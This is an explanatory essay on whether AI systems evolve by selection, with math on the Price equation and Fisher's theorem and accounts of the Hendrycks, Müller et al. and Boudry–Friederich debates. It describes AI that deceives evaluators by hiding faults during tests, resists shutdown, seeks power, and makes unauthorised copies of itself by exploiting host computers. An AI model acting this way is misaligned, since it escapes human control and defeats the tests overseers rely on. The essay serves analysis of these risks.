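# Evolution of AI systems without a fixed loss function: random variation, selection and self-improvement

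## Loss functions, fitness and the conditions for selection

In evolution without a fixed loss function, a population of AI systems changes as systems are copied, altered and deleted, and no formula scores how good each one is. Engineers usually build AI with a loss function, a formula that scores how badly a system does at some task. They start with a neural network, a large arithmetic function whose adjustable numbers, called weights, determine what it does, and run a program that changes the weights to lower the score.

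If a few thousand programs run on shared servers, some will be copied more than others, perhaps because users like them or because they cost little to run. If the copies also differ slightly from the originals, and operators delete programs that have fallen out of use, the population will change even though nobody has specified what it should become. Biological evolution has produced eyes and wings through this kind of change.

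Writers on AI disagree about what to expect from such populations. Some hold that selection will act on AI whether or not anyone sets a goal. Others say that people breed AI, and that blind selection does little to shape it. Still others expect AI systems to design their successors instead of mutating at random. They all borrow terms from biology, most importantly "fitness", which biologists and programmers use in nearly opposite senses.

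### Training on a loss

Gradient descent is the standard way of lowering a loss. It changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list of weights and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. The learning rate η is a small positive number that sets the length of the step.

For example, a small network might multiply one input by a weight θ₁, another by a weight θ₂, and add the results. Its only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and the correct answer 5, and the loss is the squared error. With both weights at 0, the output is 0 and the loss is 25. The slopes of the loss are −10 for θ₁ and −20 for θ₂, so raising either weight would lower the loss, and raising θ₂ would lower it twice as fast. With a learning rate η of 0.05, the first step changes the weights to 0.5 and 1.0, the output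 to 2.5 and the loss to 6.25. A second step changes the weights to 0.75 and 1.5 and the loss to 1.56.

Gradient descent trains a single network, not a population. It uses the formula for the loss to calculate a separate correction for each weight before changing any of them. This makes it efficient, but it also means that training cannot start until someone supplies a loss function smooth enough to have a gradient.

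### What selection requires

Selection requires much less. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ (variation), different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). Lewontin wrote that the population will change while these conditions hold.

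His wording of the heredity condition was too strong. Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that the trait has to pass to the offspring, but fitness need not. If tall individuals have more offspring this year and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects how many offspring they have. Software easily meets the corrected condition, since a copied file keeps nearly everything in the original.

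The list names no mechanism of inheritance and does not require scarcity. Lewontin notes that two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster. He also describes experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA molecules in a solution with a copying enzyme and raw materials. Copying errors produced variants, and one of these resisted a chemical that slows replication. With the chemical present, the original type doubled every 4.1 minutes and the resistant type every 2.0 minutes. Without it, both doubled every minute. If the raw materials last, one original molecule becomes about 29 after twenty minutes with the chemical, while one resistant molecule becomes about 1,000. The experimenters chose what went into the solution, but no step in this growth scored the molecules.

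The conditions for selection do not require variation to be random either. Godfrey-Smith holds that selection can act on variation that already tends to be useful, although selection may then explain less of the result. He also thinks the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology, because preference and choice play a part in much of what biologists call natural selection. If he is right, showing that an engineer wrote the changes or that a customer chose between them does not alone settle whether AI systems evolve. Those facts may still strongly affect the direction the process takes.

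Deleting programs is not enough to meet the conditions for evolution by natural selection. If operators remove the weaker half of a set of programs and nobody copies the rest, the mix of programs has changed but none has reproduced. Godfrey-Smith treats this kind of culling as a fragment of evolution by natural selection.

### Assigned fitness and realised fitness

To use selection as a tool, a programmer has to supply a fitness function, a score that determines which candidates the program copies. Eiben and Smith give a recipe for finding an equation that fits a set of data in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*. The program holds 100 candidate equations. It adds up the prediction errors of each and takes the inverse as its fitness, so a low error means a high score. It draws 50 parents with probability proportional to fitness, pairs them at random and swaps pieces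 between partners to make 50 children. It then replaces a piece of each child with a random new one and combines the children and parents to form the next generation.

The fitness in this recipe is a loss function with its sign reversed. The search uses variation and selection, but a person fixed the target in advance, so the recipe is not an example of evolution without a set objective.

In nature the order is reversed, because realised fitness is the number of copies or descendants a variant actually leaves, which can only be counted afterwards. Eiben and Smith draw the same contrast between a quantity that drives reproduction and one that results from it. Lichocki, Keller and Floreano (2012), in *Differences in the Concept of Fitness Between Artificial Evolution and Natural Selection*, warn biologists who run evolutionary algorithms that the two definitions conflict. *What you always wanted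 to know about genetic algorithms* gives the example of the cheetah, whose speed looks like a goal only in hindsight, since stealth or a different metabolism might have given the same advantage.

The two kinds of fitness can differ within one population. A company may rank its models by a test score while its staff keep copying and adapting a cheaper model that scores worse. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes w for a type's actual relative growth and U for a performance function. The two agree only when U includes every force that changes the frequencies, which is a demanding condition for AI systems in the real world.

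Realised fitness also has to be measured over a set period. Godfrey-Smith describes two types of organism whose members always split into two, one type after a day and the other after two days. Individuals of both types have the same number of offspring, but the fast type multiplies by 2 per day and the slow type by about 1.41, so the fast type takes over. Some programs can copy themselves in seconds while others are copied only at the next release, a year later, so a count of copies means little unless the period is specified.

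Copies can also accumulate by luck. Drift is change in a population through chance differences in copying, as when a disk failure happens to destroy most programs of one type. The philosopher Samir Okasha proposes separating drift from selection by splitting each actual count into an expected number and a deviation from it. Godfrey-Smith rejects this proposal because a count can match its expected value by accident. He holds instead that selection acts on a trait only if differences in that trait helped to cause the differences in reproduction.

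The causal test also rules out traits that spread only because they accompany a selected trait. Suppose one vendor's programs are cheap and also open with a polite greeting. Buyers choose them for the price, so the greeting spreads too, although it didn't influence the choice. Price and greeting are correlated traits, which means they change together and selecting for one also changes the other. The test is hard to apply to AI systems observed from outside, because the spread of a trait is not in itself evidence that the trait made any difference.

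### The Price equation

George Price, in 1970, found an exact way to divide any change in a population's average into a part due to unequal copying and a part due to everything else. Let each agent have a trait z, a number, and leave w copies. Let Δz be the difference between the average trait of an agent's copies and the agent's own trait. A bar marks an average over the starting population, and E means the same thing. Then

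Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The new average is the copies' trait value weighted by how many copies each agent left, which is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Subtracting the old average z̄ gives the change in the average, Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄, because E(wz) − w̄z̄ is the covariance by definition.

For example, four agents with trait values 0, 0, 1 and 1 might leave 1, 1, 2 and 2 copies respectively. The average trait value starts at 0.50, and the average number of copies is 1.5. The covariance between trait value and number of copies is 0.25. Dividing this by 1.5 gives an increase of 0.17 in the average trait value, to 0.67. Counting the copies gives the same average, since four of the six have trait value 1.

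Suppose that copying is imperfect and one of the four copies of the trait-carrying agents loses the trait. Δz then averages −0.25 for those agents, and the transmission term is −0.17, which exactly cancels the gain from selection. Three of the six copies carry the trait, so the average is back at 0.50, although selection was just as strong as before. Godfrey-Smith discusses a more elaborate case, due to the philosopher Robert Brandon, with twelve individuals and strong inheritance (a one-unit difference between parents predicts a 0.74-unit difference between offspring). The successful individuals have higher trait values, but the next generation is identical to the last because offspring tend to fall slightly below their parents.

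The equation also shows how selection resembles gradient descent. The selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of relative fitness on the trait. In the example, that is 0.25 times 0.67, again 0.17. Frank builds on this to write natural selection, gradient descent and many other algorithms in one form, in which a slope drives change and a second quantity rescales it. In a population, the existing variation rescales the slope, so a trait that is the same in all the agents cannot respond to selection, however steep the slope. In an algorithm, the designer chooses how to rescale it. Frank also shows that as a population narrows towards a single point, the slope measured across individuals becomes an ordinary gradient.

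This kinship is limited, because the Price equation only describes how a population changed. Frank himself calls its rule of change tautological, because it defines fitness by comparing the frequencies before and after. Every population with some variation in a trait therefore has a slope of fitness on that trait, but in the general case an observer learns the slope only after the copying is over, whereas gradient descent needs its slope beforehand. An association between a trait and copying also doesn't show that the trait caused the copying. If a disk failure had produced the copy numbers 1, 1, 2 and 2, the arithmetic would be the same, but the process would be drift.

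### Fisher's theorem

Ronald Fisher, the statistician and biologist, had claimed in 1930 that fitness rises at a rate equal to its genetic variance. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) calls his statement ambiguous and credits Price with the exact reading. A simple version follows from the Price equation if the trait is fitness itself, so that z = w. Assume that there is no mutation and that each type's fitness stays constant, so that every copy will leave as many copies as its parent did. The transmission term is then zero, and the covariance of w with itself is its variance:

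Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄

Harris (2026) derives the same formula in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. A variance is never negative, so average fitness never falls. In the example, the variance is 0.25 and the average number of copies rises from 1.50 to 1.67, then to 1.80 and 1.89 in later generations. It approaches 2.00 but never exceeds it, because selection without mutation can only change the proportions of the variants present at the start.

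Both assumptions can easily fail. Lewontin thought that selection often, and perhaps usually, depends on the make-up of the population, in which case a type's fitness changes as its rivals become more or less common. In the extreme case of a server with room for exactly four programs, each program leaves one copy on average in every generation, however quickly some variants displace others. The gain in fitness also depends on inheritance. *The Price Equation Program* splits the variance in fitness into an inherited part and an environmental part, and only the inherited part carries over to the next generation. A program that spread because its host had a fast connection adds to the variance, but its copies don't inherit that advantage.

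Mutation does more damage. Most mutations in organisms lower fitness, Harris explains, so selection pushes the average up while mutation pulls it down, and the population settles where the two balance. That point need not lie at the highest fitness available. For a population that mutates at random around a single peak, he gives the long-run growth rate as

λ = f_max × (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

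where f_max is the fitness at the summit, d the number of dimensions in which types can vary, and ν the square of the typical mutation size divided by the width of the peak. Let d be 2. On a peak no wider than a typical mutation, ν is 1 and the population grows at 38 per cent of the summit rate, because so many offspring land on the slopes. A peak half as high and ten times as wide supports about 45 per cent of the taller peak's summit rate, so its population wins. Harris calls this "survival of the flattest" and cites experiments with viruses that confirm it.

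### Gradient, objective, evaluator, copying

Arguments about AI evolution tend to conflate four things. A process has a gradient if something computes the slopes and follows them. It has a written objective if someone has stated in advance what counts as better. An evaluator is the test, market, person or program that determines which variants survive to be copied. Differential copying means only that some heritable variants leave more copies than others.

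| Process | Gradient | Written objective | Evaluator | Differential copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network trained on a loss | yes | yes | no | no |
| Eiben and Smith's search for an equation | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A breeder choosing dogs by eye | no | no | yes | yes |
| Spiegelman's RNA | no | no | no | yes |

Real projects combine features from different rows. If a laboratory trains ten networks by gradient descent and builds its next model from the best one, it adds an evaluator and a little differential copying to a process that had neither. Some problems have a clear objective but no usable gradient, and Eiben and Smith note that an algorithm can then only estimate the slopes by trying out candidates. They also describe interactive systems in which people steer the evolution of designs and artworks by picking what they like. These users act as evaluators even though they may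 be unable to say what they are looking for until they see it.

Evolution in nature shows that differential copying can produce adaptation without a loss function or any other written objective. AI systems on sale do have evaluators, however, because every buyer judges them in some way. A safety test may have a written objective and a careful scoring procedure and still have no effect on selection if nobody uses the result when deciding which system to copy.

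## The view that selection will act on AI whether or not anyone sets a goal

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects competition between companies and between armed forces to determine which AI systems people copy. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that developers would otherwise use to steer it. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. From this he concludes that the most influential AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, will probably be selfish. Some developers may build altruistic agents, but he expects selfish ones to outcompete them.

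Hendrycks illustrates the argument with two invented futures. In the happy one, which he considers highly improbable, a laboratory called OpenMind discovers a simple algorithm for human-level intelligence. It sells the algorithm at a price that discourages rivals, so its well-meaning researchers shape most of the world's advanced AI. In the other, many companies adapt agents to their own purposes, check them less and less as they prove reliable, and copy whichever designs work best.

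### Lewontin's conditions applied to software

Hendrycks restates Lewontin's conditions as variation, retention and differential fitness. He expects variation because an army needs agents for defence, a company needs agents that raise profits, and individuals will adapt a general model to their own lives. Developers also have a reason to keep a variety of models, because several different models together tend to be more accurate than one.

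Hendrycks uses the word "retention" for heredity. It happens when a developer copies a model or adjusts an existing one. Hendrycks also counts agents that imitate earlier agents, and even models that developers train from scratch, since developers reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked before.

As evidence of differential fitness, he cites products that gained or lost users. Microsoft made Internet Explorer necessary for certain websites and prevented people from removing it, but users still left as it became slow and incompatible with newer sites. Chrome spread instead, and Microsoft's newer browser, Edge, now uses the same underlying technology. Some browser designs had more successors than others even though nobody gave browsers a fitness function.

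Such a broad account of retention makes the conditions easy to meet but the result hard to measure. Hendrycks holds that evolution needs only similarity between versions, whereas Godfrey-Smith also requires reproduction. An observer can count the copies of a downloaded model, but it is much less clear what to count in one of Hendrycks's examples, where rivals imitate TikTok by pushing short clips on their own users. The imitation descends partly from TikTok and partly from the rival's earlier app, so the number of copies w in the Price equation has no obvious value.

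Even where all three conditions hold, they imply only that traits which cause more copying will tend to spread. Hendrycks reaches his conclusion by adding premises about the environment in which AI develops:

| Step in the argument | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Traits that cause more copying tend to spread | Lewontin's conditions |
| The population changes quickly | Short generations and large differences in copying |
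| Developers' safety measures do not set the direction | Strong competition and little coordination |
| Harmful traits cause more copying | Buyers who cannot detect the harm or do not mind it |
| AI systems do not cooperate with people | AI systems that no longer need people |

### How fast and how intense

Hendrycks expects AI to evolve quickly mainly because its generations are short. A human generation takes decades, while he imagines agents that, once released, change thousands of times an hour. Short generations would let a small advantage spread quickly. Suppose one agent in a hundred has a trait that lets it make 5 per cent more copies per generation than its rivals. Agents with the trait will make up half the population after about 94 generations, which takes less than two years with a new generation every week but most of a century with one release a year. A generation here means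 a round of copying among competing variants, so a program that rewrites itself a thousand times an hour but has no rivals does not go through a thousand rounds of selection.

Hendrycks thinks selection will be intense because developers compete, and he argues that their competition has been eroding safety for decades. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero was given only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. It could master other games too, but people could no longer easily follow how it reached its decisions. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, then acquired abilities that their developers had not anticipated. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users got it to explain how to build a bomb.

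In this history, developers repeatedly chose performance over transparency, but opacity itself may not have helped any system spread. They adopted deep learning, the training of large neural networks, because it worked better, and opacity came with it. This partly supports Hendrycks's worry, since a harmful trait can spread by accompanying a useful one. It also means that a transparent method that performed as well would face no disadvantage.

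### From copying to selfishness

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it increases an agent's own propagation, often at the expense of others. It need not involve any intention. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner, so a gene for sparing all cubs would become rarer as the killers' genes spread.

The definition also covers much ordinary commerce. Hendrycks writes that an AI that automates a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, also describes as selfish those systems that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AI. With selfishness defined this broadly, predicting that selfish AI will spread is close to predicting that popular products will spread.

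More worryingly, Hendrycks predicts that selection will favor AIs that deceive, preserve themselves and pursue power. An AI can spread by looking useful as well as by being useful, and people who reward a model for answers they believe will sometimes reward it for repeating their mistakes. Operators are less likely to switch off an agent that their daily work depends on, so such agents last longer. Agents with more influence and resources can do more for their owners, which encourages the owners to keep them. Hendrycks also expects an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" to outperform one told "don't break the law", because the first has more options.

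Whether it outperforms depends on enforcement. Suppose the 5 per cent advantage in the earlier example comes from fraud. If auditors find and delete one in ten of the fraudulent agents in each generation before they reproduce, the fraudulent agents as a group leave 5.5 per cent fewer copies than their honest rivals, and the trait dies out. Lewontin's conditions hold with or without the auditors, so they don't determine whether fraud spreads.

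Hendrycks considers whether selection might instead favour AI that helps people, as it has favoured cooperation in many animals. Reciprocity works while both sides benefit, but he thinks that far more capable AI would have as little reason to cooperate with people as people have to cooperate with ravens. Kin selection favours helping a relative when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. AI systems would be much more closely related to each other than to people, so he expects them to favour their own kind. Competition between groups would favour groups made up only of AI once people contributed nothing to mixed ones. He allows that more intelligent AI might be more moral, but this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems act on them.

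All of this concerns AI that has surpassed people and can manage without them. While people still supply the hardware and do most of the copying, serving them is one of the surest ways for an AI system to spread. Hendrycks accepts that the outcome depends on the environment. He writes that unprecedented global and economic coordination could prevent the competition on which natural selection depends.

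### An early forecast

Concern about software that evolves is older than modern AI. Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, predicted that within fifty to a hundred years people would design organisms that reproduce and evolve into something other than their original form. They thought economic incentives made this unavoidable. They also thought any medium able to hold a lot of information gives rise to patterns that spread by taking over its resources. Their main example was computer viruses, one of which had spread through an American research network in autumn 1988 and stopped computers at many universities and national laboratories.

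Yet Farmer and Belin acknowledged that the computer viruses of the time did not evolve naturally. Random changes almost always broke them, and programmers made most of the improvements. To evolve as freely as living things, software would have to survive being altered, and people would ultimately need programs that could write other programs. Farmer and Belin expected the change to be extremely rapid once it began. Reproduction would be partly under conscious control, which they compared to Lamarck's theory that organisms pass on traits acquired during their lives.

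### Evolvable AI

In April 2026, evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels argued in *Evolvable AI* that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They define evolvable AI as systems "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". Besides a network's weights, the written instructions that steer a model, the rule by which it learns and the settings in which it runs could all vary, and successful versions could spread.

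In the paper's breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, as when researchers repeatedly vary a model's instructions and keep the versions that score best. In its ecosystem scenario, AI variants compete in an open environment without human-set criteria, and those that persist, capture resources or evade restrictions become more common. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, the paper treats selfish behaviour as the default in such an ecosystem, partly because parasites emerged in Tierra, a digital world of self-copying programs.

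Digital evolution could outpace biology because learning can be inherited, as well as because generations are short. A model's copies can inherit what it has learned once that learning is stored in its weights, whereas people who learn French do not pass it on through their genes. In the Price equation, inherited learning makes the transmission term positive. If every copy starts out 0.05 better than its parent did on some trait, the average rises by 0.05 per generation even when all the agents leave the same number of copies.

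AI systems can also exchange parts. Developers already merge the weights of separate models and use adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change what a model does. Müller and colleagues compare this borrowing to the way bacteria acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from other lineages. As the technology site Stuff explains their idea, a language model could predict what functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find and incorporate code that provides them. It might therefore not have to wait for a helpful random mutation.

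Directed variation of this kind would speed up adaptation. But if a model designs a useful variant and selection only spreads it, the direction of change depends largely on the model's abilities and aims. Human engineers can use the same tools to design variants that are easier to control.

Müller and colleagues think AI could become dangerous before it matches human intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of rabies, a simple virus that manipulates the mammals it infects. Software could exploit human weaknesses too, and the authors think language models can already exploit the desire for affection. AI could also harm people without manipulating them. Because AI systems and people share resources, the authors expect an efficient self-replicating system to divert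 some that people need to survive.

The rabies example shows that a simple replicator can manipulate a far more complex host. It is weaker evidence about how easily a new replicator could acquire that ability, because the virus acquired it over a long history of infecting mammals. An AI replicator would have to adapt by the faster routes the paper describes, or start with abilities its developers gave it.

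### Breeding for intelligence

Thousands of years of breeding have made domesticated animals more controllable, but Müller and colleagues think that AI differs because of the trait under selection. Farmers breed for more milk or a calmer temperament, and neither helps a cow control its own reproduction. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which Müller and colleagues expect to make systems better at deceiving people and escaping control. If more capable systems tend to be less controllable, developers could lose control without selecting for disobedience.

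For example, suppose a developer tests four AI systems, makes one copy of each of the two low scorers and two copies of each of the two high scorers, and retires the originals. The developer could reliably shut down all of the originals except one of the high scorers. Four of the six copies are therefore controllable, so the controllable share has fallen from 75 to 67 per cent, although the developer looked only at the test scores. If controllability were unrelated to the scores, the share would on average have stayed at 75 per cent.

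How strongly the two traits are linked in real AI systems is an empirical question, and a developer could refuse to copy any system that resists shutdown. The authors reply that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They therefore want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and absolute. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that breeders can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures.

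In the comparison with antibiotics, resistant bacteria keep dividing after the drug has killed the others. An AI system that evades its breeder gains a similar advantage only if it can copy itself or get someone else to copy it.

### What has not yet happened

Müller and colleagues concede that AI systems still depend on people to maintain them and that deployment policies limit open-ended evolution. Work on self-improving AI remains largely in sandboxes, which are closed environments under human oversight. According to The Brighter Side of News, they also concede that no known agent can fully replicate itself. Müller and colleagues think the breeder scenario is less likely than the ecosystem scenario to end in catastrophe. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Boudry, who regards today's AI as domesticated, believes they agree with him that selection alone does not make AI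 selfish or dangerous.

In their July 2026 reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting and made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in host computers. They call this "not yet a consequence of evolution", but argue that it opens the way to the ecosystem scenario. A program that makes only identical copies provides heredity but not the variation that selection needs.

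## The view that AI is bred by people, not shaped by blind selection

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that this will make AI selfish. Dogs meet the conditions too, since they vary, inherit temperament from their parents, and differ in how many puppies they leave. Yet breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, often by killing the aggressive ones or preventing them from mating.

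Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts with a broad sense of natural selection and ends with a narrow one. In the broad sense, selection occurs whenever a heritable difference affects copying, whoever or whatever does the selecting. His conclusion about selfishness depends on the narrow sense, blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Like Godfrey-Smith, Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether a population evolves, but they think it greatly affects which traits spread.

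### Darwinian spaces

Lewontin's conditions are minimal, and populations can meet them to different degrees. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith compared populations by placing them in an imaginary "Darwinian space", where each dimension measures one feature of how a population evolves. Paradigm cases, which fit Darwin's theory best, lie in one region, and marginal cases lie further away.

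One dimension is the accuracy of copying, which has to be high enough to preserve useful traits but low enough to allow some changes. Boudry and Friederich report that copying DNA produces about one error in 100,000 letters before repair. After repair, the rate in complex cells is generally no more than one in ten billion.

Another dimension is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, meaning whether a small change in design usually makes only a small difference to success. A population can improve step by step on a smooth landscape, but on a rugged one a small change is often disastrous. A third dimension is how much an individual's success depends on its own features. A program scores high if it spreads because it runs faster than its rivals, and low if it spreads because a large company happened to install it. Godfrey-Smith also considers whether a population has specialised reproductive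 parts, such as the egg and sperm cells of animals.

Paradigm Darwinian populations have plentiful variation, accurate copying, a fairly smooth fitness landscape and specialised reproduction. Slime moulds are marginal cases because they don't clearly separate reproductive cells from the rest, empires because they grow at different rates without clearly producing offspring, and most computer viruses because they copy themselves without mutating.

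Boudry and Friederich expect AI to differ from the paradigm cases in several ways:

| Dimension | Paradigm case | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Small adjustments and complete redesigns |
| Source of changes | Copying errors and recombination | Largely engineers, who can predict some of the effects |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | From many lineages, because companies borrow from each other |
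| Selection | Blind | By people with some foresight |

They think natural selection "loses traction" when improvements pass freely between lineages. If a rival can adopt a useful feature within weeks, the feature spreads without its first owner leaving more descendants. This alone is not very reassuring, because bacteria also exchange genes widely and still adapt quickly.

Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to the last row. Even if all the variation were random, a breeder would still decide which animals mated, and the breeder's wishes would set the direction of change. Predicting which traits will spread therefore requires knowing what the selectors want as well as the population's place in a Darwinian space. Boudry and Friederich turn to domestication for that.

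### The domestication argument

Biologists usually call animals domesticated when people control their reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are much more thoroughly domesticated. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild with other language models and making slightly altered copies of itself. Some developers use evolutionary algorithms, but they still decide when to run them and what to do with the results.

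People who control reproduction can select for the traits they want. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to try to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit, which would make those systems less likely to reproduce. They quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who predicts that systems with even a slight edge in serving people will multiply. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes the same side and argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive and even sycophantic, so that it flatters users and agrees with them too readily.

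Domestication in this sense does not guarantee gentleness. Breeders have selected some fighting dogs for viciousness, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. Boudry and Friederich would call those systems domesticated as long as people controlled which ones the army copied.

The dispute is partly about the word "selfish". Boudry and Friederich call an AI agent selfish if its own continued existence is one of its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. Hendrycks's definition depends only on propagation, so it could even cover a cocker spaniel's floppy ears, which lead people to breed more cocker spaniels. Boudry and Friederich allow that one can describe the dog's genes as manipulating its breeders, but they think this adds nothing to the explanation that breeders like floppy ears. A chatbot that gains users by flattering them could therefore be selfish by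 Hendrycks's definition but fully domesticated by theirs.

### Why competition need not favour selfishness

A single breeder can insist on docility, but competition between AI companies can produce results that none of them intended. Boudry and Friederich accept this but reply that buyers do most of the selecting in a market, so the products that satisfy them are the ones that spread. According to Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, companies have an incentive to make AI safe and accurate if that is what consumers want, and they will hurry to correct a chatbot that encourages suicide.

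Boudry and Friederich cite aviation and nuclear power as older technologies in which competition did not erode safety. Airlines compete for passengers, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, serious security failures came to light and led to costly settlements that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources, measured by deaths per unit of energy and including its accidents, although early critics expected competition to build cheap reactors quickly to erode safety standards.

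These cases show that an industry can become safer while companies compete. They are weaker evidence that competition makes it safer, because governments regulated both industries. Boudry and Friederich themselves say the result depends on consumer preferences for safety, stringent regulation and liability laws. Airline passengers also have an unusually strong reason to care about safety, because a crash could kill them. When a firm buys an AI agent to cut its costs, most of the harm may fall on other people. If buyers neither notice a harm nor suffer from it, their choices will not select against it.

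AI also has many more uses than a reactor. Engineers can list the main ways a reactor fails, such as loss of coolant, and regulators can write rules for each. The dangers of AI include people using it to make biological weapons and systems seizing computing power, and there may be others nobody has thought of yet. Boudry and Friederich concede that this may make AI hard to regulate. But they argue that a system with many uses will also undergo many tests, and they see no reason why those tests should favour selfishness.

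Another difficulty is that developers don't fully understand how their systems work. Boudry and Friederich answer that, for most of history, breeders selected animals and crops without knowing about DNA. Plant breeders still use radiation to cause random mutations and keep the useful results. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry repeats the comparison in response to the objection that developers can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, though he adds that selecting in this way is "not without risk". Breeding has also produced dangerous surprises, such as potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. No breeder had chosen this harmful trait, though it didn't make the potatoes selfish.

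### Systems that recognise a test

Unlike a potato, an AI system might understand how people are selecting it. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to build systems with situational awareness, meaning some conception of what they are, how they were trained and how they affect the world. Such systems would be more powerful, so companies have a strong incentive to build them. A selfish system with this awareness could pretend to be docile to survive selection.

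Boudry and Friederich agree that it probably would. But they object that this system is already selfish, so its pretence can't explain how it became selfish. For natural selection to explain that, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without the designers noticing and effectively selecting against the trait. They know of no compelling reason to expect this.

Their charge of circularity applies only to deception that serves an existing motive. Selection can also favour deceptive traits without any motive, as in Boudry's example of moths with deceptive wing markings. He argues that a language model in use differs from a moth because its future copying doesn't depend on how well it deceives. During development, however, its copying might depend on this.

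Suppose two variants each break a safety rule in 1 per cent of ordinary tasks. The first breaks it at the same rate during tests, but the second never does. If a tester sets 200 tasks and rejects any variant that breaks the rule, the first has about a 13 per cent chance of passing and the second is certain to pass. The tester wants an obedient system and controls which variants reproduce, but still favours the one whose fault doesn't appear in tests. Harris likewise argues that selection can favour deceiving evaluators even when people set the fitness function.

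How far deception could develop this way depends on how often developers discover it. Boudry says AI laboratories respond to apparent deception by retraining their models and selecting against it in later releases. This works against deception they find, but it doesn't affect the second variant in the example unless someone also observes that variant outside the tests.

### Going feral

Boudry and Friederich's reassurance depends on people controlling how AI systems reproduce. Domestic animals go feral when they escape and breed without human control. AI systems would go feral if they began copying themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do. If the copies also varied, blind selection could act on them as they competed for computing time and money.

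In this case Boudry and Friederich largely agree with Hendrycks. They expect many generations of such competition to produce AI systems with animal-like agency, which might seek dominance and aggressively resist being switched off. They illustrate the danger with Domingos's "Robotic Park", an imaginary walled jungle in which an army tries to breed the ultimate soldier. Millions of robots fight for control of a factory, and the factory makes more robots like the winners. Boudry and Friederich can't rule out that someone will set up such a contest deliberately, or that human error will let AI systems go feral.

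An escaped system might plan its own evolution and decide which features to keep, if it were intelligent enough. Boudry and Friederich consider this plausible and see no reason why selection by such a system would be blinder than selection by people.

Boudry has since written that some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, either by accident or because someone releases them on purpose. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and concedes that such agents, like resistant bacteria, would be hard to eradicate. Yet he expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Humans did drive several large animal species to extinction, but Boudry replies that feral AI, unlike early humans, would have to compete with domesticated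 AI working for people. This defence depends on developers being able to keep very capable AI domesticated.

Blind selection might not make AI wholly selfish either. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which human and AI populations affect each other's growth. In the model, selection favours the heritable behaviour that produces the most long-run growth, which under some conditions is a mix of benefiting people and serving the AI itself.

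When conditions vary, a lineage that mixes two behaviours can grow faster than one that sticks to either. Suppose AI systems that help people leave three copies each in years when people can reward them, and half a copy on average in other years. Systems that look after themselves do the reverse. If the two kinds of year alternate, a lineage that always helps grows by about 22 per cent a year over the long run, and so does one that never helps. A lineage in which each member is equally likely to help or not grows by 75 per cent every year. In the paper's model, however, selection does not favour any helpful behaviour if the help is too poorly targeted.

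### Chess programs and general agents

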